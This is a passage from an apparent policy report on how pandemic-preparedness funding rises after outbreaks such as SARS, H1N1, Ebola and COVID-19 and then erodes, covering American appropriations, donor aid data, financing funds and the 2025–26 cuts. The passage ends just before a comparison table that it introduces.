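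The conventions that followed Chernobyl required little spending, and governments had agreed on them quickly. Some duties in the health regulations also required little spending, such as naming an office that the WHO could reach at any hour, and nearly all countries fulfilled them. Legal duties achieved much less for laboratories and trained epidemiologists, which cost money every year.

### Influenza and the charge of overreaction

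The influenza money in the PHEP figures was a small part of a larger boom. From 2003 the H5N1 strain of avian influenza spread among poultry in East and Southeast Asia and killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. Most of them had handled sick birds, but experts feared that the virus would evolve to spread between people. President Bush announced a national strategy in November 2005, and Congress approved about $6 billion over the next year. State health departments eventually received $550 million of this, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. Most of the rest paid for antiviral drugs, vaccines and new ways of making them.

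The pandemic that came was caused by a different virus, a new H1N1 strain that appeared in North America in April 2009. The WHO declared a pandemic in June, and Congress added more than $7 billion. In the United States, most of the vaccine arrived after the autumn wave had peaked. About 12,500 people died there, fewer than in many ordinary influenza seasons, but they were much younger than usual, so more years of life were lost than the death toll suggests.

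Critics accused the WHO of raising a false alarm. A report adopted by the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly in 2010 called the response wasteful and secretive, and the BMJ, a medical journal, showed that some of the WHO's advisers had ties to drug companies. An independent review published in 2011 found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions, though it criticised the WHO for keeping the names of its emergency committee's members secret. The review also concluded that the world was poorly prepared for a severe pandemic.

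Such criticism can lead a government to cut spending, as it did in France. The government had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, but only about 6 million people took it, and the health minister was ridiculed. The state had more than 1.5 billion masks in 2009, but by early 2020 it had about 117 million usable surgical masks for adults and none of the more protective kind. Embarrassment was not the only cause of the decline, because officials had also decided to make employers responsible for protecting their own staff. The United States had no comparable scandal, but it too failed to replace most of the roughly 85 million protective masks it handed out in 2009.

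### What East Asia kept

Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore suffered three of the worst SARS outbreaks outside mainland China. South Korea escaped SARS almost entirely but had the largest MERS outbreak outside the Middle East in 2015, after one traveller passed from hospital to hospital. All four turned the experience into laws and standing organisations:

| Place | Deaths in the earlier outbreak | What the government built | COVID-19 deaths per million people, 2020 |
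|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 299 (SARS) | Centre for Health Protection (2004), a new disease control law (2008), isolation wards | about 20 |
| Taiwan | 37 (SARS) | National Health Command Center (2004), stronger Communicable Disease Control Act | 0.3 |
| Singapore | 33 (SARS) | Stronger Infectious Diseases Act, colour-coded alert system, a network of clinics for outbreaks | about 5 |
| South Korea | 38 (MERS) | Wider contact-tracing powers, emergency approval of tests, a stronger disease control agency | about 18 |

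The American figure for 2020 was about 1,050.

Some of these preparations clearly mattered. In 2015 South Korea had no quick way to approve tests from private companies, so its parliament changed the law. In December 2019 the country's disease control agency rehearsed its response to an unknown coronavirus in a family returning from China. South Korea authorised a company's COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020, when it had fewer than 20 known cases. At that time most American laboratories were waiting for a CDC test that turned out to be faulty. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and activated its command centre three weeks later, before it had found its first case.

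The death rates are weaker evidence. Australia and New Zealand had almost no experience of SARS but kept deaths very low in 2020, mainly by closing their borders, which is easier for islands. Japan had no SARS outbreak either, and its death rate was close to South Korea's. Many people in East Asia already wore masks when they were ill, and SARS had strengthened that habit regardless of government policy. Mainland China drew the same lesson from SARS and built a national system for reporting unusual pneumonia, but officials in Wuhan did not use it properly in December 2019.

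Canada also reformed after SARS, which killed 44 people there, nearly all in the Toronto area. The government founded the Public Health Agency of Canada in 2004. The agency survived, but it let protective masks in the national stockpile expire, and in 2019 it restricted the alerts that its early-warning unit could send. Canada had about 410 COVID-19 deaths per million people in 2020, far more than under the four Asian governments but fewer than in the United States. Drills may explain part of the difference, since an agency that holds them every year is more likely to notice expired masks.

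Even the successful systems worked best against the kind of outbreak that had prompted them. Singapore planned for hospitals and travellers but overlooked crowded dormitories for migrant workers, where most of its 2020 COVID-19 cases occurred. Hong Kong contained the virus for two years but did not persuade enough of its oldest residents to get vaccinated. When Omicron spread there in early 2022, about 9,000 people died within a few months, and for a time the city's death rate was among the highest recorded in the pandemic.

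## Ebola, 2014 to 2019

Michaud, Moss and Kates report in *The U.S. Government and Global Health Security* that by 2014, two years after the deadline in the International Health Regulations, only 64 of 196 countries said they met the minimum standard for detecting and reporting outbreaks. The WHO was short of money. Its budget for outbreaks and crises in 2014 and 2015 was $228 million, about half the budget for the previous two years.

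In March 2014 Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola, which spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone. The WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August. At its height, the epidemic caused as many as a thousand new cases a week. More than 28,000 people caught the disease and more than 11,000 died.

### The American supplemental

American agencies first paid for their Ebola response out of existing budgets. They had spent more than $770 million before Congress approved any new money, according to *The U.S. Response to Ebola*, a brief from the American health policy organisation KFF. That autumn doctors diagnosed four cases in the United States, and Ebola became an issue in the midterm elections. President Obama asked Congress for $6.2 billion on 5 November, the day after the elections, and Congress approved $5.4 billion in December.

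By then new cases in Liberia had been falling for weeks. The American military built 11 treatment centres there, and nine of them never had an Ebola patient. A year after the vote, the aid agency USAID still hadn't committed about $1.3 billion of its share.

| Part of the emergency supplemental | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Response and recovery abroad | 2,834 | 52% |
| Preparedness abroad | 909 | 17% |
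| Response in the United States | 1,147 | 21% |
| Research on vaccines, drugs and tests | 515 | 10% |
| Total | 5,405 | 100% |

More money went to the American response than to preparedness abroad, although the United States had only a few patients. This fits Fox's argument that both fear and the number of deaths affect spending. The boom was also almost entirely emergency money. Apart from the Ebola package, American funding for global health stayed at about $9.2 billion (KFF, 2014).

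CDC received $597 million of the $909 million for preparedness abroad and had to commit it by the end of September 2019. USAID received the other $312 million, which had no end date. In July 2015 the government announced that it would spend $1 billion over five years in 17 countries under the Global Health Security Agenda, an international partnership launched the year before. Congress had already voted nearly all of that money in the supplemental, so adding the pledge to the supplemental would count it twice.

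### The funding cliff of 2019

The deadline made the drop in funding easy to predict. In late 2017 Michaud and colleagues warned that an expanded American programme might shrink when the money ended. The Trump administration had asked for 12% less for global health security in 2018 than in 2017, and wanted to pay for USAID's part with unspent Ebola money.

In January 2018 CDC told staff that it expected to scale back or end its epidemic prevention work in 39 of 49 countries, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in KFF's *CDC To Cut Back Disease Prevention, Surveillance Operations In 39 Foreign Countries*. Government Executive (2018) called the expected drop in funding a fiscal cliff and reported an earlier estimate that CDC would have to withdraw 80% of its staff from 35 countries. The countries facing cuts included Congo, which had just had its eighth Ebola outbreak.

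Advocates were organised by this time, and a coalition representing more than 200 organisations and companies asked the health secretary to reconsider the cuts, according to Bangor Daily News' *CDC to cut global disease outbreak prevention by 80 percent* (2018). In *Penny-wise, pandemic-foolish* (Center for Policy Impact in Global Health, 2018), Gavin Yamey compared the cuts to disconnecting a smoke alarm that had just saved the house. He pointed out that CDC-trained health workers had helped contain the 2017 Congo outbreak.

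The administration said it supported the Global Health Security Agenda and wanted to extend it for five years, but critics pointed to its budgets. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, blamed the planned withdrawals on the administration's decision not to ask Congress for money to continue the work. In April 2019, InterAction, an alliance of aid organisations, was still asking Congress to replace the expiring funds (*CDC Global Health*, 2019).

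Congress did replace much of the money. The table uses figures from KFF's *The U.S. Government and Global Health Security*, a 2023 edition of the brief by Michaud and colleagues, and leaves out the Defense Department's programmes:

| Fiscal year | CDC base budget, $ million | USAID base budget, $ million | One-off money, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 63 | 73 | 0 |
| 2015 | 55 | 73 | 909 (Ebola) |
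| 2016 | 55 | 73 | 146 (Zika) |
| 2017 | 58 | 73 | 0 |
| 2018 | 108 | 73 | 100 (unspent Ebola money) |
| 2019 | 108 | 100 | 38 (unspent Ebola money) |
| 2020 | 183 | 100 | 0 |

CDC's $597 million in emergency money averaged about $119 million a year over five years. Its base budget rose by $125 million between 2017 and 2020, enough to replace that yearly amount. KFF attributes the 2020 increase partly to the approaching end of the emergency money. Congress settled the 2020 budget in December 2019, so the increase was not a response to COVID-19.

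The share of the increase that the two agencies kept depends heavily on how the five-year money is counted. If it is counted in the year Congress voted it, they had kept only about 14% by 2020, after adjusting for inflation. But no one expected them to spend $909 million in 2015. Spreading it evenly over five years moves the peak to 2018, at about $460 million including leftover Ebola money, and raises the share to about 40%.

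By March 2020 the two agencies had paid out about $1 billion for this work from the money voted in 2015 to 2019, according to GAO's *Global Health Security* (2021). American officials in the 17 main partner countries judged that most of the abilities they tracked, such as testing samples and reporting outbreaks, had held steady or improved since 2016 and 2017. Their scores may be generous, because they were grading programmes their own government paid for. The officials also reported weak institutions and shortages of money and trained staff, and animal health had lagged behind human health. At one veterinary laboratory in Ethiopia, GAO photographed a damaged outer door and exposed wiring.

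### Donor funding in 2013, 2015 and 2017

The United States was the largest donor. Brookings' *Preparing for pandemics such as coronavirus* (2020) reports an analysis of international health funding before, during and after the epidemic. The researchers, who included Yamey, examined how much of it paid for "global functions", meaning work that benefits many countries at once. They counted three kinds: public goods such as research on neglected diseases, control of threats that cross borders, and leadership such as setting priorities. Control of cross-border threats included some treatment of patients, such as care for drug-resistant tuberculosis, because it helps to stop diseases from spreading between countries.

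The researchers combined two databases. The Creditor Reporting System, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, records aid project by project, and G-FINDER, an annual survey, tracks research on diseases of poverty. The researchers searched descriptions of 84,011 health projects for keywords in seven languages and found 21,172 that might qualify. They then read the records and assigned each qualifying project to its main purpose. They also looked for epidemic projects among 37,910 humanitarian ones, but kept those totals separate because the descriptions were poor.

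All the amounts are disbursements in 2017 prices, so the retention shares need no further adjustment:

| Donor funding, $ billion | 2013 | 2015 | 2017 | Retention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All global functions | 5.9 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 0.79 |
| Control of cross-border threats | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.64 |
| Epidemic preparedness and response | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| The same, with humanitarian projects | 0.22 | 1.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

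The researchers interpret this as panic followed by neglect, because epidemic funding accounted for most of the rise and then halved within two years. Total health aid grew by $3.5 billion between 2015 and 2017, so a shortage of donor money alone doesn't explain the drop. The share going to global functions fell from 29% to 24%, almost back to its 2013 level of 23%.

Retention looks worse in narrower funding categories, which is a reason for caution. Much of the 2015 money went to fighting Ebola, and the database rarely separates preparedness from response. The fall in funding could therefore mean that donors abandoned prevention, or that treatment centres closed because they had no patients. In 2017 donors still spent more than twice as much on epidemics as in 2013.

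Three years are also too few to show when the boom peaked or where the decline ended. Some of the 2017 money came from the American five-year fund, so funding might have fallen further in later years. The study shows that funding did not stay at its 2015 level, but not that the decline was a mistake. However, Yamey's separate estimate that preparedness needed another $3.4 billion a year suggests that even the peak was too low.

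The series is so short partly because reading thousands of project descriptions takes a long time. *Tracking financing for global common goods for health* later trained software to sort the projects. On test data, the software's total was $2.24 billion, compared with $2.25 billion from human readers. It misclassified some individual projects, but the errors presumably cancelled out.

Research funding followed a similar course. G-FINDER has tracked Ebola research funding separately since 2014. The annual total roughly tripled in 2015, to around $600 million, and fell the next year. Some of that fall was planned, because about two thirds of the research money in the US supplemental appropriation had to be committed by September 2016, and the largest clinical trials were over by then.

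Canadian government scientists had designed an Ebola vaccine that protected monkeys by 2005, but it then went largely unfunded for years. A trial in Guinea in 2015 found that it worked very well, and health workers gave it to more than 300,000 people during the next large outbreak, in Congo. Because the vaccine remained available, the budget for Ebola research could fall without leaving the world as unprepared as it had been in 2013.

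### Three funds for the next outbreak

Since money had arrived so late in 2014, governments and international agencies created several funds to have it ready in advance.

The WHO set up its Contingency Fund for Emergencies in 2015. Governments contribute voluntarily, and the WHO can release up to $500,000 within a day of a request. When Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in May 2018, the WHO immediately released $1 million from the fund. But each payment leaves less for the next outbreak until donors refill the fund, and they were slow to reach the original target of $100 million. The fund lets the WHO respond before new donations arrive, but it still depends on donors staying interested between emergencies.

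The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, for which Kim had struggled to find donors, opened in 2017 and relied mainly on insurance. Investors bought $320 million of bonds, and insurers took on another $105 million of risk. The bonds paid interest, as much as 11 percentage points above the market rate on the riskier ones, but in a pandemic investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go to poor countries. Donors, chiefly Japan and Germany, paid about $100 million in premiums over three years.

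Investors wanted conditions that nobody could manipulate, so payment depended on official counts of cases and deaths. For Ebola, payment required at least 250 deaths, with at least 20 in a second country, and the outbreak had to be still growing. For a coronavirus, 12 weeks also had to pass from the start of the outbreak. These conditions protected investors from paying for small outbreaks, which are the cheapest to stop. This kind of insurance suits earthquakes better, because an earthquake does its damage before anyone files a claim.

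The World Bank said in 2016 that such a facility could have provided $100 million for West Africa in July 2014, three months before money on that scale arrived. An Ebola outbreak began in eastern Congo in August 2018, and CDC (2019) reported 907 cases and 569 deaths by 7 March 2019. More than 2,200 people eventually died. The insurance in the final version of the facility paid nothing because too few people died outside Congo: four in Uganda and none in any other neighbouring country. A smaller cash fund within the facility, financed mostly by Germany, provided about $60 million.

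Olga Jonas, an economist who had worked at the World Bank, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the bonds served investors better than countries at risk, and that the money should have gone to preparedness. The insurance finally paid out $196 million for COVID-19 in April 2020. The 12-week wait had ended in late March, and analysts then had to confirm that cases were growing in the eligible countries. The payout was shared among 64 countries and averaged about $3 million each. The Bank dropped its plans for a second version that summer.

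The facility had one advantage over voluntary contributions, because investors could not take their money back when public interest faded. But when it made no payouts, the donors seemed to be paying interest for nothing and had little reason to continue.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) has lasted longer. It started at Davos in January 2017 with $460 million from Germany, Japan, Norway, the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. CEPI pools multi-year funding commitments and pays companies and universities to develop vaccines that have little commercial market. Its scientists keep working between outbreaks. CEPI had funded three COVID-19 vaccine projects by 23 January 2020, before the WHO declared an emergency.

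CEPI still has to raise its money in rounds. In 2022 it sought $3.5 billion for its next five years, and donors pledged about $1.5 billion at its main fundraising summit. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Health Security* records an American proposal for a further $500 million, which Congress did not enact. A multi-year fund delays the risk of donors losing interest but doesn't remove it.

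### Warnings before COVID-19

A World Bank working group led by Peter Sands, a former head of the bank Standard Chartered, wrote *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*, the 2017 report that helped popularize the phrase. The report blamed fading memories for the failure to invest, much as the fear-apathy theory does, but its remedies were financial. The group wanted countries to pay the recurring costs of preparedness from their own taxes. It also wanted the International Monetary Fund and investors to consider epidemic risk when assessing a country's economy, so that finance ministers would have a reason to care about preparedness in years without an outbreak.

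After Ebola, the Obama administration created a directorate for global health security and biodefence within the National Security Council, which was supposed to keep epidemics on the President's agenda. The directorate's head, Timothy Ziemer, left in May 2018 during a reorganisation of the office under John Bolton, the new national security adviser. His departure became public in the same week that Congo declared an Ebola outbreak.

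Beth Cameron, who had set up the National Security Council's global health security directorate, wrote in 2020 that the Trump administration had closed it and left no senior official in the White House responsible only for pandemics. Tim Morrison, who ran the office that absorbed it, replied that the administration had merged three overlapping teams and kept the experts. He said the council had grown too large under Obama. Both accounts fit the known facts, since the staff and their duties partly survived but the separate office and its senior leader did not. The administration also published a national biodefence strategy in 2018 and, as Congress required, a global health security strategy in 2019. Nobody can reliably tell whether a separate directorate would have changed the response to COVID-19. President Biden restored the directorate on his first day in office.

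The WHO and the World Bank created the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board in 2018 to check whether governments were keeping their promises. In its first report, in September 2019, the board warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. In their Project Syndicate article, Brundtland and Sy added that no government had fully funded or carried out the International Health Regulations. They estimated that acceptable preparedness would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year and return at least ten times as much. The board had no money to give and no power over anyone's budget.

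## COVID-19 and its aftermath, 2020 to 2026

About three months after the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's warning, a fast-moving respiratory virus appeared in Wuhan, China. Gulf News' *World leaders renew commitment to pandemic preparedness* reports that the head of the WHO has linked COVID-19 to more than 20 million excess deaths between 2020 and 2023 and more than $10 trillion in economic losses. If the size of a shock determined the size and duration of the prevention funding that followed, COVID-19 should have produced the largest and longest-lasting boom.

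### Response money and preparedness money

In *Financing the Pandemic Cycle*, Fan, Kim and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 health aid totalled $91.6 billion from 2020 to 2023, most of it for responding to the pandemic. They also catalogued 31 grants, loans, insurance schemes and purchasing arrangements from 15 funding agencies, and found that 23 of the 31 were for the response phase. Their chapter is in the fourth edition of Disease Control Priorities, a reference work that compares health measures by their evidence and cost.

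Aid for preparedness also rose, from a very low level. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which produced the estimates by Micah and colleagues, counted $6.5 billion from 1990 to 2021, less than 1% of health aid (Think Global Health). Donors gave about $1.8 billion of that in 2020 and 2021, or about $900 million a year, compared with an average of roughly $160 million a year over the previous three decades. The increase over 2019 was smaller than these averages suggest, because Ebola had already pushed spending up.

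IHME's figures for later years cover all health aid, which fell to $39.1 billion in 2025, less than half its 2021 peak (Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025)). Much of that decline was the expected end of response spending. But the 2025 total was also the lowest in more than 15 years, so it was below the pre-pandemic level and the retention share is negative. Health aid fell 21% between 2024 and 2025 alone, after most of the COVID-19 money had already gone.

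The decline is continuing. OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further* (2026) projects that direct health aid from its member donors will fall by 29% to 46% between 2024 and 2026. Malaria and tuberculosis control face cuts of around 60%, and the laboratories and health workers these programmes fund are often the ones that detect a new disease. Low-income countries have little domestic money to replace this aid, since almost 80% of their funding for pandemic prevention, preparedness and response comes from abroad.

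### What Congress did with the American plan

In September 2021 the Biden administration published a plan to spend $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on defences against future pandemics. More than a third was for vaccines, including the ability to design, test and approve one within 100 days. Eric Lander, the President's science adviser, compared the plan to Apollo. It was one of four large requests, and Congress enacted none of them:

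| Date | What the administration asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | $30 billion over four years | Congress left it out of the infrastructure law |
| September 2021 | $65.3 billion, with about $15 billion to start | The House passed about $10 billion and the Senate passed nothing |
| March 2022 | $88.2 billion over five years | Not enacted |
| March 2023 | $20 billion | Not enacted |

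Fading memories can't explain the first two failures. When the House voted on the preparedness money in November 2021, COVID-19 was killing more than 1,000 Americans a day. The money was in the same bill as child care, climate and tax measures, and the whole bill failed when Senator Joe Manchin withdrew his support. In March 2022 Congress also dropped $15.6 billion for the COVID-19 response, after House Democrats objected to taking part of it back from the states. Evidently, a shock can open a policy window without making preparedness anyone's first priority.

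Some preparedness work went ahead with one-off emergency money. The administration used it for Project NextGen, a $5 billion programme to develop better coronavirus vaccines and treatments, and for most of a $3.2 billion grant that lets health departments hire and train staff over five years. In June 2023, Congress took back about $27 billion of unspent COVID-19 money of all kinds as part of a deal on the federal debt limit.

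BARDA's ordinary budget rose from $562 million in 2020 to $1.05 billion for 2026, an increase of about half after inflation. But the yearly preparedness grants to health departments continued to lose value.

### The Pandemic Fund

The main new source of international preparedness money is the Pandemic Fund, which the G20 governments launched in November 2022 and the World Bank hosts. It gives grants to low- and middle-income countries for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers. The need is much larger than the Fund. The Independent Panel's *Financing pandemic prevention, preparedness and response* (2025) estimates that preparedness requires an extra $10 billion to $15 billion a year in international money, plus $50 billion to $100 billion that can be released quickly once a pandemic starts. Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, chaired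 the panel, which the WHO set up in 2020 to review the response to COVID-19.

The Fund has awarded about $1.4 billion in three rounds:

| Round | Grants, $ million | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2023 | 338 | 19 |
| Second, 2024 | 547 | 28 |
| Third, February 2026 | 500 | 20 |

The Pandemic Fund's second round of grants included $129 million that it rushed to countries with mpox, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Fund allocates second round of grants to boost pandemic preparedness*. In the third round, grants ranged from $12 million for Tajikistan to $40 million each for three regional bodies (Pandemic Fund (2026)). Countries have asked for more than six times the money the Fund had available.

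Its fundraising has stalled. In 2024 the Fund sought $2 billion for the following two years, and by the end of a pledging event in Brazil it had $982 million (Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*). The Biden administration had promised $667 million of that, so all other donors together had pledged about $315 million. Those pledges, added to the roughly $2 billion the Fund had already raised, brought the total to about $3 billion, and its June 2026 factsheet still lists "nearly US$3 billion" (Pandemic Fund (2026)). If that total includes American pledges that the Trump administration does not honour, the Fund has considerably less to spend. Even the full total comes to only about $0.8 billion a year since the launch, or 5% to 8% of the panel's estimate of the need.

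The Fund prefers to cite a portfolio of $11.5 billion. Its own grants make up 12% of that, and the rest is $4.0 billion from the recipient countries' budgets and $6.1 billion from other international sources, such as development banks. Some of this money might have gone to similar work anyway, so the portfolio figure does not measure how much spending the Fund caused.

The Pandemic Fund's early results are encouraging but hard to judge. Its *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026) reports training for more than 140,000 health workers. It also tracks 31 outbreaks against the "7-1-7" target, which gives a country seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to report it and seven more to complete the first response. About half met the target, compared with 14% in the previous report. But the earlier figure was based on a handful of outbreaks, and the results come from a subset of projects.

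In May 2026 an Ebola outbreak in Central and Eastern Africa forced the Pandemic Fund to choose between preparedness and response. The outbreak was caused by the Bundibugyo virus, which has no vaccine, and the WHO declared an international emergency on 17 May. The Fund's board then made up to $220.6 million available. According to the Fund's *Statement from the Voting Members of the Governing Board* (2026), up to $175.7 million of this, or 80%, would come from redirecting existing projects. Much of the money would still pay for laboratories and surveillance, and having it ready allowed the board to act within two weeks. But less will be left for the projects' original purposes unless donors replace it. Meanwhile the OECD projects that health aid will fall by 47% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 54% in Uganda, both of which had active Ebola outbreaks.

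### What the Pandemic Agreement requires anyone to pay

In May 2025 the WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, after more than three years of negotiation. Countries that join it will have to plan for pandemics, monitor diseases that pass between animals and people, and support research and local manufacturing. The text does not let the WHO order lockdowns or vaccinations, although opponents in several countries claimed that it would.

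The agreement is not yet in force because governments have not finished an annex on sharing pathogens and their benefits. Under the annex, countries would quickly supply samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, drugs and tests they produce during a pandemic, at least half of it as donations. Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026, but the World Health Assembly is now expected to consider it in May 2027, according to Gulf News. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. In a July 2026 draft of the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), heads of state "look forward to a timely conclusion".

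The agreement will not require any government to pay a fixed sum, even once it takes effect. It asks countries to maintain or increase their own spending within their means, and shares a "coordinating financial mechanism" with the amended International Health Regulations, which took effect in September 2025. The Independent Panel says the mechanism is meant to find and coordinate sources of money and make use of voluntary contributions, and doubts that it can solve the shortage. The donation rule for manufacturers comes closest to a compulsory payment, but it would apply only to companies that sign contracts with the WHO. After SARS, governments accepted duties to build laboratories and surveillance without creating a fund to pay for them, and they have largely done the same again.

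### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services cancelled about $11.4 billion of COVID-19 grants to state and local health departments and other groups, saying that the pandemic was over. The grants were emergency money that was due to end anyway, but health departments were using them for laboratories, vaccination and monitoring of other diseases, and some had to lay off staff within days. A group of states sued, and a federal judge blocked the cancellations in those states.

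The department also turned against the technology that had produced vaccines fastest in 2020. In May 2025 it cancelled Moderna's contracts, worth up to $766 million, for vaccines against pandemic influenza. These used messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs the body's cells to make part of the virus. In August it began winding down 22 more mRNA projects worth almost $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said such vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections, a claim many vaccine scientists disputed. The department had meanwhile committed $500 million to an older method that uses whole inactivated viruses. This partly offset the cancellations, so total spending on pandemic vaccines does not show how much support for the faster technology fell.

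The United States, which had been the WHO's largest donor, left the organisation on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. The WHO reduced its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion and cut its staff. The White House's Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress had created in 2022, lost nearly all its staff in 2025, although its legal duties remained. Gerald Parker, the administration's senior biosecurity adviser, resigned that July.

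American cuts account for most of the fall in global health aid in 2025. The United States reduced its financing by 67%, or more than $9 billion, according to Think Global Health (2025). Britain and Germany also cut their health aid and moved money to defence, while France's cuts reflected doubts about how well the aid was spent (Euronews (2025)). ISGlobal (2026), a research institute in Barcelona, calculates that total French aid will fall by about a third between 2023 and 2026 and German aid by more than 36%, with British aid down 45% from its recent peak.

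This has affected the funds that depend on these donors. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, raised a little over $9 billion for 2026 to 2030 against a target of $11.9 billion (Center for Global Development's *Mind the Gap*). The WHO's Contingency Fund for Emergencies, created after the Ebola epidemic, paid out $55.5 million in 2024 but received only $22 million.

### What survived or grew

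Wastewater monitoring was rare before COVID-19 and is now routine in many countries. Infected people shed virus into sewers whether or not they see a doctor, so one sample can cover a whole town. Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues report in *Responding to Pandemic Risk*, another Disease Control Priorities chapter, that sewage in several cities signalled rises in Omicron cases five to ten days before they appeared in official counts. The American network covers more than a thousand sites but has relied heavily on emergency money, and the White House proposed cutting its budget from about $125 million a year to $25 million. The European Union has given its monitoring a firmer basis with a 2024 law on urban wastewater, which requires member states to organise health surveillance of sewage and makes treatment plants and health authorities work together on it.

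Genomic surveillance, which tracks how pathogens change by reading their genetic material, also spread quickly. According to the WHO, 54% of countries could do this in March 2021 and 68% could by January 2022. Keeping the sequencing machines running may be harder than buying them. Sharma and colleagues point out that sequencing can look like poor value to a country with little money and no current outbreak, even though it greatly benefits the rest of the world. They conclude that outside donors should help pay for it, but relying on donors leaves it exposed to the aid cuts.

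Manufacturing shows the limits of one-off investment most clearly. Aspen, a South African company, won the right in March 2022 to sell its own version of a COVID-19 vaccine across Africa, but received no orders. Britain spent more than £200 million on a national vaccine manufacturing centre and sold it in 2022, before it had opened. Later schemes tried to guarantee demand. Gavi's programme, worth up to $1.2 billion over ten years, pays African manufacturers once they produce approved vaccines and win orders. The European Commission pays companies up to €160 million a year to keep enough capacity ready for 325 million doses, or about €0.50 per dose of capacity. This resembles Project BioShield's guaranteed market, except that the Commission pays for factories to be available as well as for what they make.

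CEPI, the vaccine fund, also took over a little of what the United States had dropped, agreeing in December 2025 to provide up to $54 million for a large trial of Moderna's influenza vaccine. In May 2025 the WHO's members agreed to raise their compulsory dues by 20%, the second such increase since the pandemic. These increases are too small to replace American money, but they go into the WHO's base budget and do not depend on a fresh appeal each time.

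### Forgetting or backlash

According to Downs, and to Price-Smith and Porecca, preparedness shrinks because people stop thinking about it. Sharma and colleagues believe that COVID-19 had a worse effect, turning public indifference into active resistance to public health measures in many societies. A forgotten programme loses money slowly because it lacks defenders, but after a backlash a politician can gain support by attacking it.

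American state laws are strong evidence of backlash, because legislators began passing them during the pandemic. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 states that had permanently weakened public health powers by September 2021, and The Washington Post put the number at 30 or more in early 2023. In Ohio, legislators overrode the Republican governor's veto to give themselves the power to cancel health orders. Idaho went further in 2025 and barred most businesses and schools from requiring vaccines or other medical treatment. Some of these laws are defensible as checks on governors who had ruled by emergency order for months. But they restrict what a health department can do in the next epidemic, however much money it has.

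Trust in scientists fell between 2020 and 2024, much more among Republicans than among Democrats. The Pew Research Center found that 87% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020, 73% in late 2023 and 76% in late 2024. Over the whole period, the share fell from 85% to 66% among Republicans and from 91% to 88% among Democrats. A 2023 survey by Gilens and colleagues suggests that people can distrust scientists and still want protection. The survey also found a drop in support for spending more on prevention, which could reflect either fatigue or hostility.

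Low trust in government may weaken a country's pandemic response even where funding is maintained. In comparisons between countries, infections and vaccine uptake during COVID-19 were more closely related to trust in government than to standard measures of preparedness such as health-care capacity (Think Global Health). These comparisons don't prove that trust saved lives, since trusted governments may also be more competent. But if the relationship is causal, a country where trust has fallen could be less prepared than before, even if it kept every laboratory it built after 2020.

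Backlash explains some of the cuts much better than others. The cancelled mRNA projects and the exit from the WHO targeted things that many voters associated with the pandemic, and the administration justified leaving the WHO largely by citing the organisation's handling of COVID-19. Britain and Germany moved money from aid to defence after Russia invaded Ukraine, so competing priorities are a more likely cause of those cuts than anger about lockdowns. Congress turned down the large preparedness plans in 2021 and 2022, too soon for people to have forgotten the pandemic, and it never voted on preparedness itself.

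### The case that neglect is overstated

On their own, American appropriations up to 2024 look like a ratchet. Congress raised CDC's and USAID's base budgets for global health security from $283 million in 2020 to about $1.19 billion in 2023, then lowered them to about $990 million in 2024. After inflation, the two agencies had kept roughly three quarters of the gain. Retention is bound to look good in the first year after a peak, but this money came through regular budgets rather than an emergency supplemental, so it was a better sign than the Ebola boom.

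Congress also resisted some of the later cuts. In January 2026 both parties backed a bill with $9.4 billion for global health, more than experts had expected (Think Global Health's *One Year Post-USAID, Global Health Funding Stuck in Limbo*). It became law the next month. Eight donor countries raised their total aid in 2025 (Health Policy Watch's *Record ODA Cuts*). Part of the fall in total health aid since 2021 is the expected end of COVID-19 response spending.

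A base budget is safer than a supplemental only while the executive branch is willing to spend what Congress appropriates. The administration closed USAID in July 2025 and ended most of its programmes, so the staff who had managed the agency's share of that larger base budget were gone. In August the President withheld about $4 billion of other foreign aid until the authority to spend it was about to expire, and the Supreme Court allowed him to do so.

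Funding can also stay above its 2019 level and still be far too low for the danger. Sharma and colleagues cite modelling that puts the chance of another respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at about 20% over the next decade. That is a little over 2% a year, about twice the rate implied by calling COVID-19 a once-in-a-century event. Models of such rare events are very uncertain, but this one implies a long-run average of about 2.5 million deaths a year.

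## What made earlier gains last or erode

After COVID-19, Congress raised the base budgets for global health security and gave a White House pandemic office legal duties. By the end of 2025, USAID, which managed part of the money, had closed, and the office had almost no staff. Yet other programmes with similar protections have lasted for decades. The table compares eleven of the earlier cases. Its last column shows what was left about ten years after the peak or the founding, or at the nearest date with usable figures. Plain decimals in that column give the share retained.

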